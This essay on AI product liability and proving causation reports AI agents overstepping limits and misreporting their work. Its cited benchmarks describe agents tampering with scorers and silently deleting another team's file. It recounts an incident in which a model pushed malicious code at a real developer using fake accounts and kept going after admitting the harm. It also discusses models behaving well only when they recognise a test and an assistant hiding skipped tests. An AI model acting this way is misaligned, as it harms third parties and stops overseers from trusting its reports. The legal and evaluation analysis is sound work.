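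Courts developed this reasoning in toxic-exposure cases, where studies show how often a disease occurs with and without exposure but not why one person fell ill. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a federal appeals court applied California law to the claims of children with limb defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. To rely on statistical proof, the children's experts had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk, and they could not. The Texas Supreme Court reasoned similarly in another Bendectin case, *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner* (1997), and added that claimants must resemble the people in the studies.

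New Jersey's highest court was less strict in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), a case about asbestos and colon cancer, and treated a doubled risk as one piece of evidence among others. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins also object to the threshold because the excess rate can understate the probability that the exposure caused the disease, so a person who falls below one half on the formula may still have a valid claim.

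Experts on AI have better tools than epidemiologists, who may not give a suspect drug to pregnant women at random. An AI expert can assign models to sessions at will and hold everything else constant.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published failure rates for many models on the same tasks. One of the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary work, reporting the share of runs with cheating averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, undermining the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and filed no report.

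GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The table applies the formula to these rates, and each entry is the minimum chance that the alternative would have avoided the cheating.

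| Model that cheated | Alternative: GPT-6.2 Astra | Alternative: Claude Fable 5.2 | Alternative: Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 80% | – | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 90% | 49% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 92% | 84% |

Someone harmed by Gemini 4 Neon who proposes Claude Fable 5.2 as the alternative falls just short of the 50 per cent threshold, since (8.0 − 4.1)/8.0 is 49 per cent. If Fable had cheated in 3.9 per cent of runs, the figure would have been 51 per cent. Someone harmed by Grok 4.7 who proposes GPT-6.2 Astra has a much stronger case, since (50.9 − 0.8)/50.9 is 98 per cent. Astra would have to cheat about 30 times as often as Gray Swan measured for that figure to fall to 50 per cent.

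Sampling error matters much more for the close comparison. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. Each model must have had more than 125 runs, the total with one variant per scenario, because 125 runs cannot yield 4.1 per cent. If each model had 500 independent runs, Astra's 0.8 per cent would be four runs. The 95 per cent range for the 49 per cent figure would then be about 14 to 70, while the range for the 98 per cent figure would stay above 95. Runs of the same scenario tend to resemble one another, so the real ranges are probably wider.

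An average over 25 scenarios can also be wrong for every individual victim. If a model cheats every time in two scenarios and never in the others, its rate is 8 per cent. If its rival cheats every time in only one of those two, the rival's rate is 4 per cent, and the formula gives a 50 per cent chance that the rival would have avoided the harm. But a victim in the scenario where both cheat would have been harmed either way, and a victim in the other would certainly have escaped. The plaintiff therefore needs the rates for a task like the one that caused the injury. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but a defendant would want its own expert to see them before a jury heard the results.

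Sometimes no competing model behaves differently enough to show that it would probably have avoided the harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured cheating on hacking exercises over 475 runs per model. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, in The Next Web, reports rates including 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. Switching from the highest of these four rates to the lowest would reduce cheating by only 35 per cent. When several companies' models have the same fault at similar rates, a plaintiff has to propose a new prompt, different training or a safeguard instead of a competitor's product.

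Whoever counts the failures should also work from the logs rather than the models' own accounts. UK AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when asked about it, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

### The July incident and its replay

AISI has also run something close to the replay a court would want, after an incident in its own tests. On 28 July 2026, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI had given agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and developers' cyber safeguards switched off. Some agents had gone outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations.

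AISI reviewed 122 runs by several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of them. It attributed 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an unrelated person's software project and used fake accounts to press that person to accept it, which Anthropic called "a severe form of dishonesty". The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

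The replay appears in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary so that it doesn't run out of room. The AISI researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access responded to its commands.

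Their edits consisted of up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the internet was real. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with all 16 clarifications, and attacked just as often with none. By the formula, clearer facts would have had no effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The chance that this instruction would have prevented the attack is therefore at least 88 per cent, and it would still be well above one half if the true attack rate were as high as 30 per cent. The researchers note that such an instruction would more often appear in a system or user prompt than in a summary.

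This kind of evidence can help a jury decide who caused what. AISI conceded that its design choices had to some degree "enabled the behaviour". A developer in Anthropic's position could argue that the tester should have explained which targets were real. The replay suggests that this explanation would not have changed the model's behaviour, but that an explicit prohibition probably would have.

It also shows why an expert has to run a model instead of questioning it. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that continuing the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued anyway. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in circumstances where their answers acknowledged the harm. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. For some models, the gap between answers and conduct shrank or disappeared when the researchers asked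 whether the maintainer was real instead of whether anyone would be harmed.

Some safeguards would also fail the causation test. In a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that its offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A plaintiff who proposed that monitor as the safer design would have a feasible alternative, but probably could not show that it would have prevented the harm.

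To learn whether the July conduct was a fluke, the AISI researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them from the start. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column gives the formula's result for a victim of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Attack rate | Lowest chance it would have avoided a Mythos 5 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
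| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 47% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 88% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 98% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | over 99% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | 100% |

A model that made no attacks in 300 runs could still have a true attack rate of up to about 1 per cent, so the entries of 100 per cent should read "about 98 per cent or more". GPT-6 Astra would have nearly halved the attack rate, but the probability that it would have spared the victim is still below one half. A newer model is also not always safer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

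The two experiments gave different results for GPT-5.5. It never delivered an attack in the 100 exercises, yet it often continued the attack in the replay. This is partly because the replay also counted preparations. GPT-5.5 also began the replay with a plan that Mythos 5 had already made and half carried out, so the replay tested whether it would stop an attack rather than whether it would start one, as the exercises did. A plaintiff would want to replay the session from its beginning, because a customer who had bought the other model would have used it from the beginning.

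### When a model recognises a test

The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but the possibility that the exercise was an alignment test also came up much more often in their reasoning. It came up in 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues hold that their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

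For a plaintiff, this means that p1 may be too low, a concern that OpenAI's training of o3 also raised. One remedy is to count only the runs in which the model's reasoning shows no suspicion of a test. Suppose an alternative never attacks in 300 runs but suspects a test in 270 of them. The other 30 clean runs are consistent with a true attack rate of up to about 10 per cent. Against Mythos 5's 60 per cent, the formula still gives at least 83 per cent. A large gap can therefore remain informative even if the alternative often suspects a test, but a gap as small as the one between Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 cannot. If the alternative suspects a test in every run, its clean record is almost no evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

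The remedy depends on detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested, which is hard. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned an alignment test while it worked, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test in 45 per cent of cases. A model whose reasoning doesn't mention a test may therefore still be able to recognise one.

Another kind of awareness can make the test overstate a model's danger, because the model might attack a target it takes to be imaginary but leave a real one alone. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included statements that the results of its commands were fabricated. But Mythos 5 also described its real target in July as simulated, and went ahead anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct in simulations as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions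 the simulation.

A model is less likely to recognise a test built from logs of customers' real work, because these logs contain fewer signs of being artificial than an invented exercise does. OpenAI has reported awareness of simulation in only 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic.

### Scenarios, rivals and lost models

According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI said its test conditions do not reflect how customers use Mythos 5. To find out what would have happened to a customer, an expert has to run both models with the safeguards that the customer's version had.

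Test limits can also make a model look safer than it is. Opus 4.8 wrote so much reasoning that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, and the researchers think its attack rate could be higher in longer tests. In runs where Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, whereas the newer Claude models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5's perfect record might not hold where an attack was easier, so a victim of an easier attack should not rely on that record to show that GPT-5.5 would have avoided the harm.

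Conversations with people are harder to replay than hacking exercises. If a different chatbot had given a different answer at the tenth message, the user would have written a different eleventh message, and a replay can't show what it would have been. Even if another model would have given better replies, those replies might not have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a child with an existing mental illness who dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Suppose it is 90 per cent likely that another model would have avoided the harmful replies, but only 50 per cent likely that the child would then have lived. If those chances are independent, the chance that the other model would have saved the child is 45 per cent.

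Comparing rival companies' products raises a different problem. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra differ in training data, size, rewards and much else, so the 98 per cent figure shows that switching models would probably have avoided the cheating, but it doesn't show which difference mattered. This evidence may be enough to prove causation, though not to prove that the rival's model was a reasonable alternative. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's view that cheating depends substantially on training techniques and "not just raw capability", which helps a plaintiff who blames the training.

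Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 come from the same company and share a name, so there are probably fewer other differences between them that could explain the fall from 60 to 0.3 per cent. But Mythos 5.1 came out later, so someone harmed by Mythos 5 would face the same timing problem as someone harmed by the original o3.

Lawsuits take years, and developers withdraw models much sooner. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in full release for only a few days. A user it harmed would need that exact version, the prompt and the serving software to rerun the exchange. Model weights are cheap to store, and Anthropic committed in 2025 to preserving those of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. American federal courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence once it should expect a lawsuit. A plaintiff may need a court order even to test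 a current model, since some, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, are available only by invitation.

By contrast, anyone can rerun a downloadable model indefinitely, but its developer has no log of what happened. Ramakrishnan observes that the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attacker used, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record its use. The need to prove causation therefore favors developers who release their models for download, which is the riskier method.

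### Weil's doubt and Ramakrishnan's reply

Gabriel Weil doubts that negligence plaintiffs can prove causation in many AI cases. Suppose a model gives advice that injures someone, and the victim proves that the developer carelessly skipped some safety tests. The victim must still show that those tests would have prevented the injury. Weil argues that models are too opaque for anyone to trace the bad advice back to the missing tests. He concludes that developers should be strictly liable, so that the victim need not connect the injury to any careless act.

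Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the requirements for proving causation when the ordinary rule would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. When a maker gives no warning, many courts presume that the injured person would have heeded one. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let women sue over DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, though they could not tell which company had made the pills. Each maker was to pay according to its share of the market. Courts loosened the rules even further for cancers caused by asbestos.

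Judges are more generous about causation when there is strong evidence of carelessness. In one case a ship's captain refused to turn back for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but a federal appeals court awarded full damages. Judge Calabresi's rule on inferring causation belongs to the same tradition. Ramakrishnan adds that jurors usually decide carelessness and causation together in a single verdict, so proof of one tends to help prove the other. Strict liability might leave some victims worse off, because judges who heard nothing about carelessness could become stricter about causation.

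Replays weaken Weil's premise, since an expert who can compare failure rates has no need to trace anything through the weights. They answer only part of his question, however. The arithmetic can settle whether the skipped tests would have revealed the fault. A model that fails with probability p will fail at least once in n independent tests with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Mythos 5 showed the conduct in 60 per cent of runs of AISI's exercises, so five runs would have revealed it 99 per cent of the time. A fault that appears once in 1,000 runs would go undetected in 1,000 tests more than a third of the time. Rerunning the model doesn't show how managers would have reacted to a bad result. Ramakrishnan's precedents are most useful here. A court could presume that a developer would have heeded its own test results, much as courts presume that customers heed warnings.

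Replays may also limit the leniency that Ramakrishnan describes. According to the American Law Institute's Restatement on physical and emotional harm, courts are especially lenient on causation when the plaintiff has done everything reasonably possible to gather evidence. A plaintiff who could have rerun the session and chose not to has a weaker claim to that leniency, and one whose reruns gave 20 per cent has an even weaker one. The case for leniency is strongest when the developer deleted the log or the model, because the plaintiff could not have done more.

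## How courts and legislators have classified AI failures

A plaintiff with convincing evidence from rerunning a chatbot can still lose a product liability case if the judge decides that the chatbot is not a product. Strict liability applies to products, while someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. American judges disagree about whether software is a product, and few have had to decide what kind of defect a model's behaviour would be.

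### Whether a chatbot is a product

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she sued the app's maker and Google, alleging that Google engineers had first built the underlying model. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway of the Middle District of Florida let most of the case continue.

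Florida follows section 402A of the 1965 Restatement, whose examples of products are tangible things such as cars and water heaters. Courts had generally refused to treat ideas or words as products. One had rejected a claim by a mother who said a video game inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product, because the injured person blamed the app for distracting a driver rather than for any idea it expressed.

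Conway applied the same division to Character.AI, treating the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia's complaints about the app's design included missing age checks, no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms.

Of these, the human mannerisms are the closest to a learned disposition, because they come largely from training and show only in the words a character writes. An age check is ordinary software that somebody could have added. If mannerisms count as part of the design, an assistant's habit of hiding skipped tests might too. A developer would reply that a false report is expression, and Conway didn't decide where the line between design and expression falls in such a case.

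Conway also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if it plays a substantial part in integrating its component into the finished product and the combination is defective. Garcia blamed the model's humanlike character, so a company that supplies a base model may be liable for how that model behaves in someone else's app.

UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists three more suits against Character Technologies from September 2025, over children aged 13 and 14 in Colorado and New York. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, before any appeals court had reviewed Conway's ruling.

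California judges had already split over product liability claims against social media platforms. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the state lawsuits by young people who say the platforms addicted them, rejected those claims but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees similar federal cases, examined the platforms feature by feature. She let the product claims over several alleged defects proceed because she found those defects comparable to flaws in tangible goods.

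The state cases continued after Kuhl's ruling. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes preparations in September 2026 for another round of test trials. But the California rule that Tobriner set out in Barker's case, which requires the maker to justify its design, helps only plaintiffs whose claims concern a product. Neither ruling binds the judges who will hear the state's chatbot cases.

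### The suits against OpenAI

After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide, his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for design defect, failure to warn and negligence. They alleged that OpenAI built GPT-4o to keep people talking by flattering them, remembering personal details and imitating empathy. The alternative designs they proposed included automatically ending conversations about self-harm and giving parents controls. To show that refusing outright was feasible, they alleged that ChatGPT already did so for requests for copyrighted text, while its rules on suicide only called for extra care.

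The family also cited OpenAI's Model Spec, but as evidence of bad design. In an amended complaint, they alleged that OpenAI had once instructed its model to refuse to discuss self-harm, but from May 2024 instructed it in the Model Spec not to "change or quit the conversation". If they are right, the model was following its specification, whereas a manufacturing defect is a departure from specification.

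In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that Adam had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards and breaking its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Misuse offers another explanation for the harm, which can defeat both a design claim and an inference of defect under the malfunction doctrine.

Zane Shamblin's parents sued over GPT-4o, claiming defective design and failure to warn, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). They alleged that the model validated his suicidal thinking, including in a four-hour exchange just before his death. They also alleged that it showed him a message about handing the conversation to a human, although no human took over.

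The false handoff could have supported a manufacturing claim. A company would seem to have little reason to specify such a message, and a jury could easily compare it with what the product did. If the model had learned to invent the message, that would look like a departure from the intended design. But the parents also accused OpenAI of deliberately aiding a suicide and alleged that it designed ChatGPT to behave this way. Arguing that the model had departed from OpenAI's intentions would have weakened that accusation.

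OpenAI has raised a different defence in a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues, among other things, that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. The first argument would not be a defence to a manufacturing claim, which does not depend on foresight, but the plaintiff would have to show that the encouragement departed from OpenAI's intended design.

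By 1 December 2026, California courts were coordinating 33 suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told a reporter for KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He is objecting to how long conversations drifted, which can happen without any single message breaking a written rule. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that brought the case with other lawyers, announced it as a negligence suit.

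State governments have mostly avoided the defect categories. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is deception, because OpenAI allegedly promoted its products as safe when they were harmful. The attorneys general also object to "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively against the user's intentions, which comes close to describing a misaligned goal. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Because the deception claim concerns what OpenAI told the public, a court can decide it without asking whether a misaligned goal was part of the design.

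### Grok and the manufacturing claim

Plaintiffs have alleged a manufacturing defect in a model in at least two cases, both against xAI. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. Her claims included strict liability for defects in design, manufacturing and warnings, according to National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

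Baldocchi explains in *Defective by Design?* that victims who sue usually sue the person who made the image. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A product claim instead targets the tool used to make the image. St. Clair must show that Grok was not reasonably safe and that its design was a substantial factor in her injury, and a jury would weigh Grok's usefulness against its risks.

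Eight days after St. Clair sued, a South Carolina woman brought a proposed class action in California. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that the suit includes both design and manufacturing claims. In her design claim, she alleged that xAI had not properly filtered its training data, used outside testers, blocked abusive requests or screened finished images. She also proposed barring Grok from posting such images and letting it delete them when the person shown objected.

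She pleaded the manufacturing claim as an alternative, in only a few lines. She alleged that Grok was defective because it made and posted the images, but did not identify a specification it had departed from. Her evidence on the design claim makes a departure hard to prove. She quoted a system prompt published by xAI that gave Grok "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions applied. An altered picture of an adult would be consistent with that prompt.

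Images of minors are different because the plaintiffs can name a specific written rule that Grok broke, if xAI had it in place at the time. According to the same woman, another xAI prompt told Grok not to create sexual material involving children. Musk also wrote that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal", KEYT reported. St. Clair alleged that one of the images depicted her as a child, and one of the four people now suing in California alleges that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor. xAI could still reply that the rule against such material was only an aim, as Baxter successfully argued about the protein targets for its gloves.

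The parties have argued for much of 2026 about where to hold the trials. xAI countersued St. Clair in Texas because X's terms require users to sue there. A New York judge ordered her case moved to Texas and in July refused to delay the move while she asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). In the California case, KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes xAI's evidence that three of the plaintiffs clicked "Got it" on a notice of updated terms. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge declined in September to pause or move that case.

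If a court applies Texas law to St. Clair's suit against xAI, she will have to show that a safer alternative design existed for her design claim, and that the product deviated from xAI's specifications or planned output for her manufacturing claim. Tiburicio Ledesma had to show the same kind of deviation when he sued Ford.

Other plaintiffs have had good reasons to plead only a design defect. With a manufacturing claim, they would have to find out what the developer intended, while a design claim in California requires the developer to justify its product. These plaintiffs also want to persuade jurors that the company chose profit over safety, which can bring punitive damages, and a manufacturing claim would imply that the company meant to build a better product.

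### The Autopilot verdict

No one disputes that a car is a product, so the court in *Benavides v. Tesla* could begin with the kind of defect. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

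Angulo and the dead woman's family argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for and did too little to make sure they paid attention. Tesla could have restricted the system to suitable highways or monitored drivers more strictly. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled for Tesla on the manufacturing claim but sent the design and warning claims to a jury. In August 2025 the jurors assigned Tesla a third of the blame and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

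Autopilot relies on neural networks, but the plaintiffs did not have to prove what the networks had learned or propose better weights. Both of their alternative designs kept the same model and added safeguards around it, much like the brake override in the Camry case.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court under a single set of product liability rules, while allowing states to adopt stronger protections. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines an AI system to include almost any software that makes predictions or decisions, so disputes like the one over Character.AI would largely disappear. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would also define generative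 AI systems as products.

Section 101 of the U.S. Senate's *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025) contains the bill's rules for developers. A developer would be liable for:

- careless design
- careless instructions or warnings
- breaking an express warranty
- selling a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse, however careful the developer was.

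To win a design claim under the bill, the injured person must meet the Restatement (Third) test for a reasonable alternative design, with the same exception for manifestly unreasonable designs. They must also prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, so the claim would be harder to win than in a California court. As with the malfunction doctrine, a jury could infer a defect from the circumstances without evidence of a specific fault.

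The bill has no separate rule for manufacturing defects. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill's drafters wrote "development or process used to produce" where older product laws refer to "manufacturing". The new wording fits a training run, but the bill does not make clear which rule applies to a goal that training gave every copy of a model.

The homeowner whose assistant lied about testing the boiler program would prefer the strict rule on defective conditions. That rule applies even if the developer took all possible care "in the design", which suggests that it covers designs as well as production errors. The developer would answer that nobody would bother to prove carelessness and an alternative design if the strict rule covered every bad design. A court that agreed would probably limit the rule to departures from the design, and would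 then have to decide whether the design is the developer's published rules or the released weights.

The homeowner could avoid this problem by relying on the warranty rule. Under the bill, an express warranty is any material, positive statement, promise or description relating to the product. If the developer had published a rule that its assistant reports every failed or skipped test, the homeowner could argue that the rule was a warranty and that the assistant broke it, whether or not the rule was also a blueprint. Such claims would give developers another reason to write vaguer rules.

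The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as introduced. Leake & Andersson thought it unclear whether the administration would support the bill, because President Trump had ordered a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy in December 2025.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a bill for state legislatures to adopt. The bill treats a highly capable general model as a product even if customers use it as an online service, and normally treats its developer as the manufacturer. Courts would keep the existing rules on manufacturing, design and warning defects, so a California judge would still have to deal with Huffman's latex glove ruling before calling a shared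 goal a manufacturing defect.

The bill requires courts to consider additional evidence when deciding whether a model is defective. Judges would ask whether people could understand and stop the model in time to prevent the harm, whether the developer had reasonable safety and security measures, and whether it tested the model adequately before release. These factors suit the homeowner's case. One is whether operators had enough information about the model's behaviour to spot a risk, and checking the assistant's report against its command log would have given them that information. Because testing failures would count, the bill partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that a product claim draws jurors' attention away from them. Following the industry's best current practice would not by itself protect a developer that fell short on these points.

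The bill would also bar a developer from defending itself on the ground that its model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". Without that rule, OpenAI could argue that an assistant's lying is not a design flaw because it violates the Model Spec. The homeowner could still use the violation to prove a manufacturing defect, because the bill bars it only as a defence. The developer could respond that the released weights are the design and that the assistant matched them exactly. The bill probably allows this response, because the developer would be claiming that the model followed its design.

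Another clause treats harmful outputs as "the product of the model", whether or not anyone foresaw them. Its likely purpose is to hold developers responsible for what their models write or do. A plaintiff might argue that it makes every output a separate product, which could bring strict liability for almost every harmful error. That seems too large a change to infer from a clause that does not mention defects.

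Developers would have to keep records of testing, incidents and the model's behaviour for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. The required records do not include the model's weights, which an expert would need to replay a session on a withdrawn model.

### Unintended actions and the American Law Institute

Congress has also begun to consider a rule based on the developer's intention. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the newsletter Transformer. A misaligned goal is by definition unintended, and under such a rule it seems not to matter how many copies share the goal or whether a safer design existed. A developer might try to escape liability by arguing that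 it intended the conduct, though few companies would want to tell a jury that. The rule would not cover a chatbot that its maker deliberately trained to keep lonely users talking.

The American Law Institute is working on principles that judges could use if legislators do not act. It announced the project in 2024 and limited it to bodily injury and property damage. The Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* quotes Geistfeld, one of the project's two reporters, as saying there was "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw" for a Restatement. He and the other reporter, Ramakrishnan, have published articles proposing different solutions to the problem of a shared goal, his based on consumers' expectations and Ramakrishnan's on negligence. Neither article states the Institute's position.

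The table applies each approach to the assistant that hides skipped tests in every copy.

| Approach | Claim over the shared goal | What the injured person has to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, design rule | Careless design | Lack of reasonable care and a reasonable alternative design |
| AI LEAD Act, strict rule | Defective condition, if the rule covers designs | An unreasonably dangerous defect, but no carelessness |
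| Future of Life Institute model bill | Manufacturing or design defect under state law | What state law requires, with evidence on control, safeguards and testing |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Unintended action | Harm to a third party from conduct the developer did not intend |
| Geistfeld | Malfunction | Performance more dangerous than consumers expect |
| Ramakrishnan | Negligence | A clear malfunction, after which a jury decides whether the developer was careless |

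These approaches also differ in whom they protect. If the boiler poisoned a neighbour as well as the homeowner, the SAFE AI draft would probably cover the neighbour but might not cover the homeowner, who was the developer's customer. The American Law Institute's principles would cover both because their injuries were physical, but not St. Clair, whose injuries were to her privacy and reputation.

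## What the defect categories leave out

The homeowner with the leaking boiler would have a harder case if the assistant had accurately reported the tests it skipped whenever its developer was checking, if the developer had never sold the assistant, or if the developer had gone bankrupt before the trial. Fear of such lawsuits may also lead developers to test less. All of these problems except the need for a sale also arise in negligence suits, though not always to the same degree.

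### A goal that responds to inspection

Inspecting a hasp doesn't change whether it is porous, so a factory can break open a sample and estimate how many of the rest have holes like those in Cronin's. But a model with a misaligned goal may behave well because it recognises a test, as the newer Claude models may have done in AISI's simulations. If so, its good test results are weaker evidence of how it will treat customers.

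Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that the goal would show in 5 per cent of tests if the model took them for ordinary work. After 100 clean tests, the chance of a hidden goal falls below 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is an even chance that a model with such a goal would recognise the whole set as tests and behave well throughout. After 100 clean tests the chance is still about 5 per cent, and a million more would not lower it. If h is the initial chance of a hidden goal and s the chance that a model with one would recognise the tests, clean results can never bring the chance below

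hs/(hs + 1 − h).

Developers rely on test results in court. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions. In its answer to the Raine family, for example, OpenAI states that GPT-4o "passed that testing", which covered users' mental health.

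In a manufacturing claim, good test results are evidence that the product matched its design when sold. If the plaintiff proves a departure anyway, it is no defence that the developer honestly trusted its tests. In a negligence suit, the developer may win if that trust was reasonable, so a model that behaves well only under test weakens a negligence claim more than a manufacturing claim. Developers will find it harder to argue that their trust was reasonable as evaluators publish more evidence that models recognise tests.

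Misleading tests also weaken the developer's argument that the intended design is the model it tested and released. The weights are the same, but the company approved the behaviour it saw in testing, and customers got something different. Suppose the assistant reported 99 per cent of its skipped tests during evaluation and 70 per cent in customers' homes. A plaintiff could argue that the first figure is the specification. That argument is untried, but it would not depend on any published rule.

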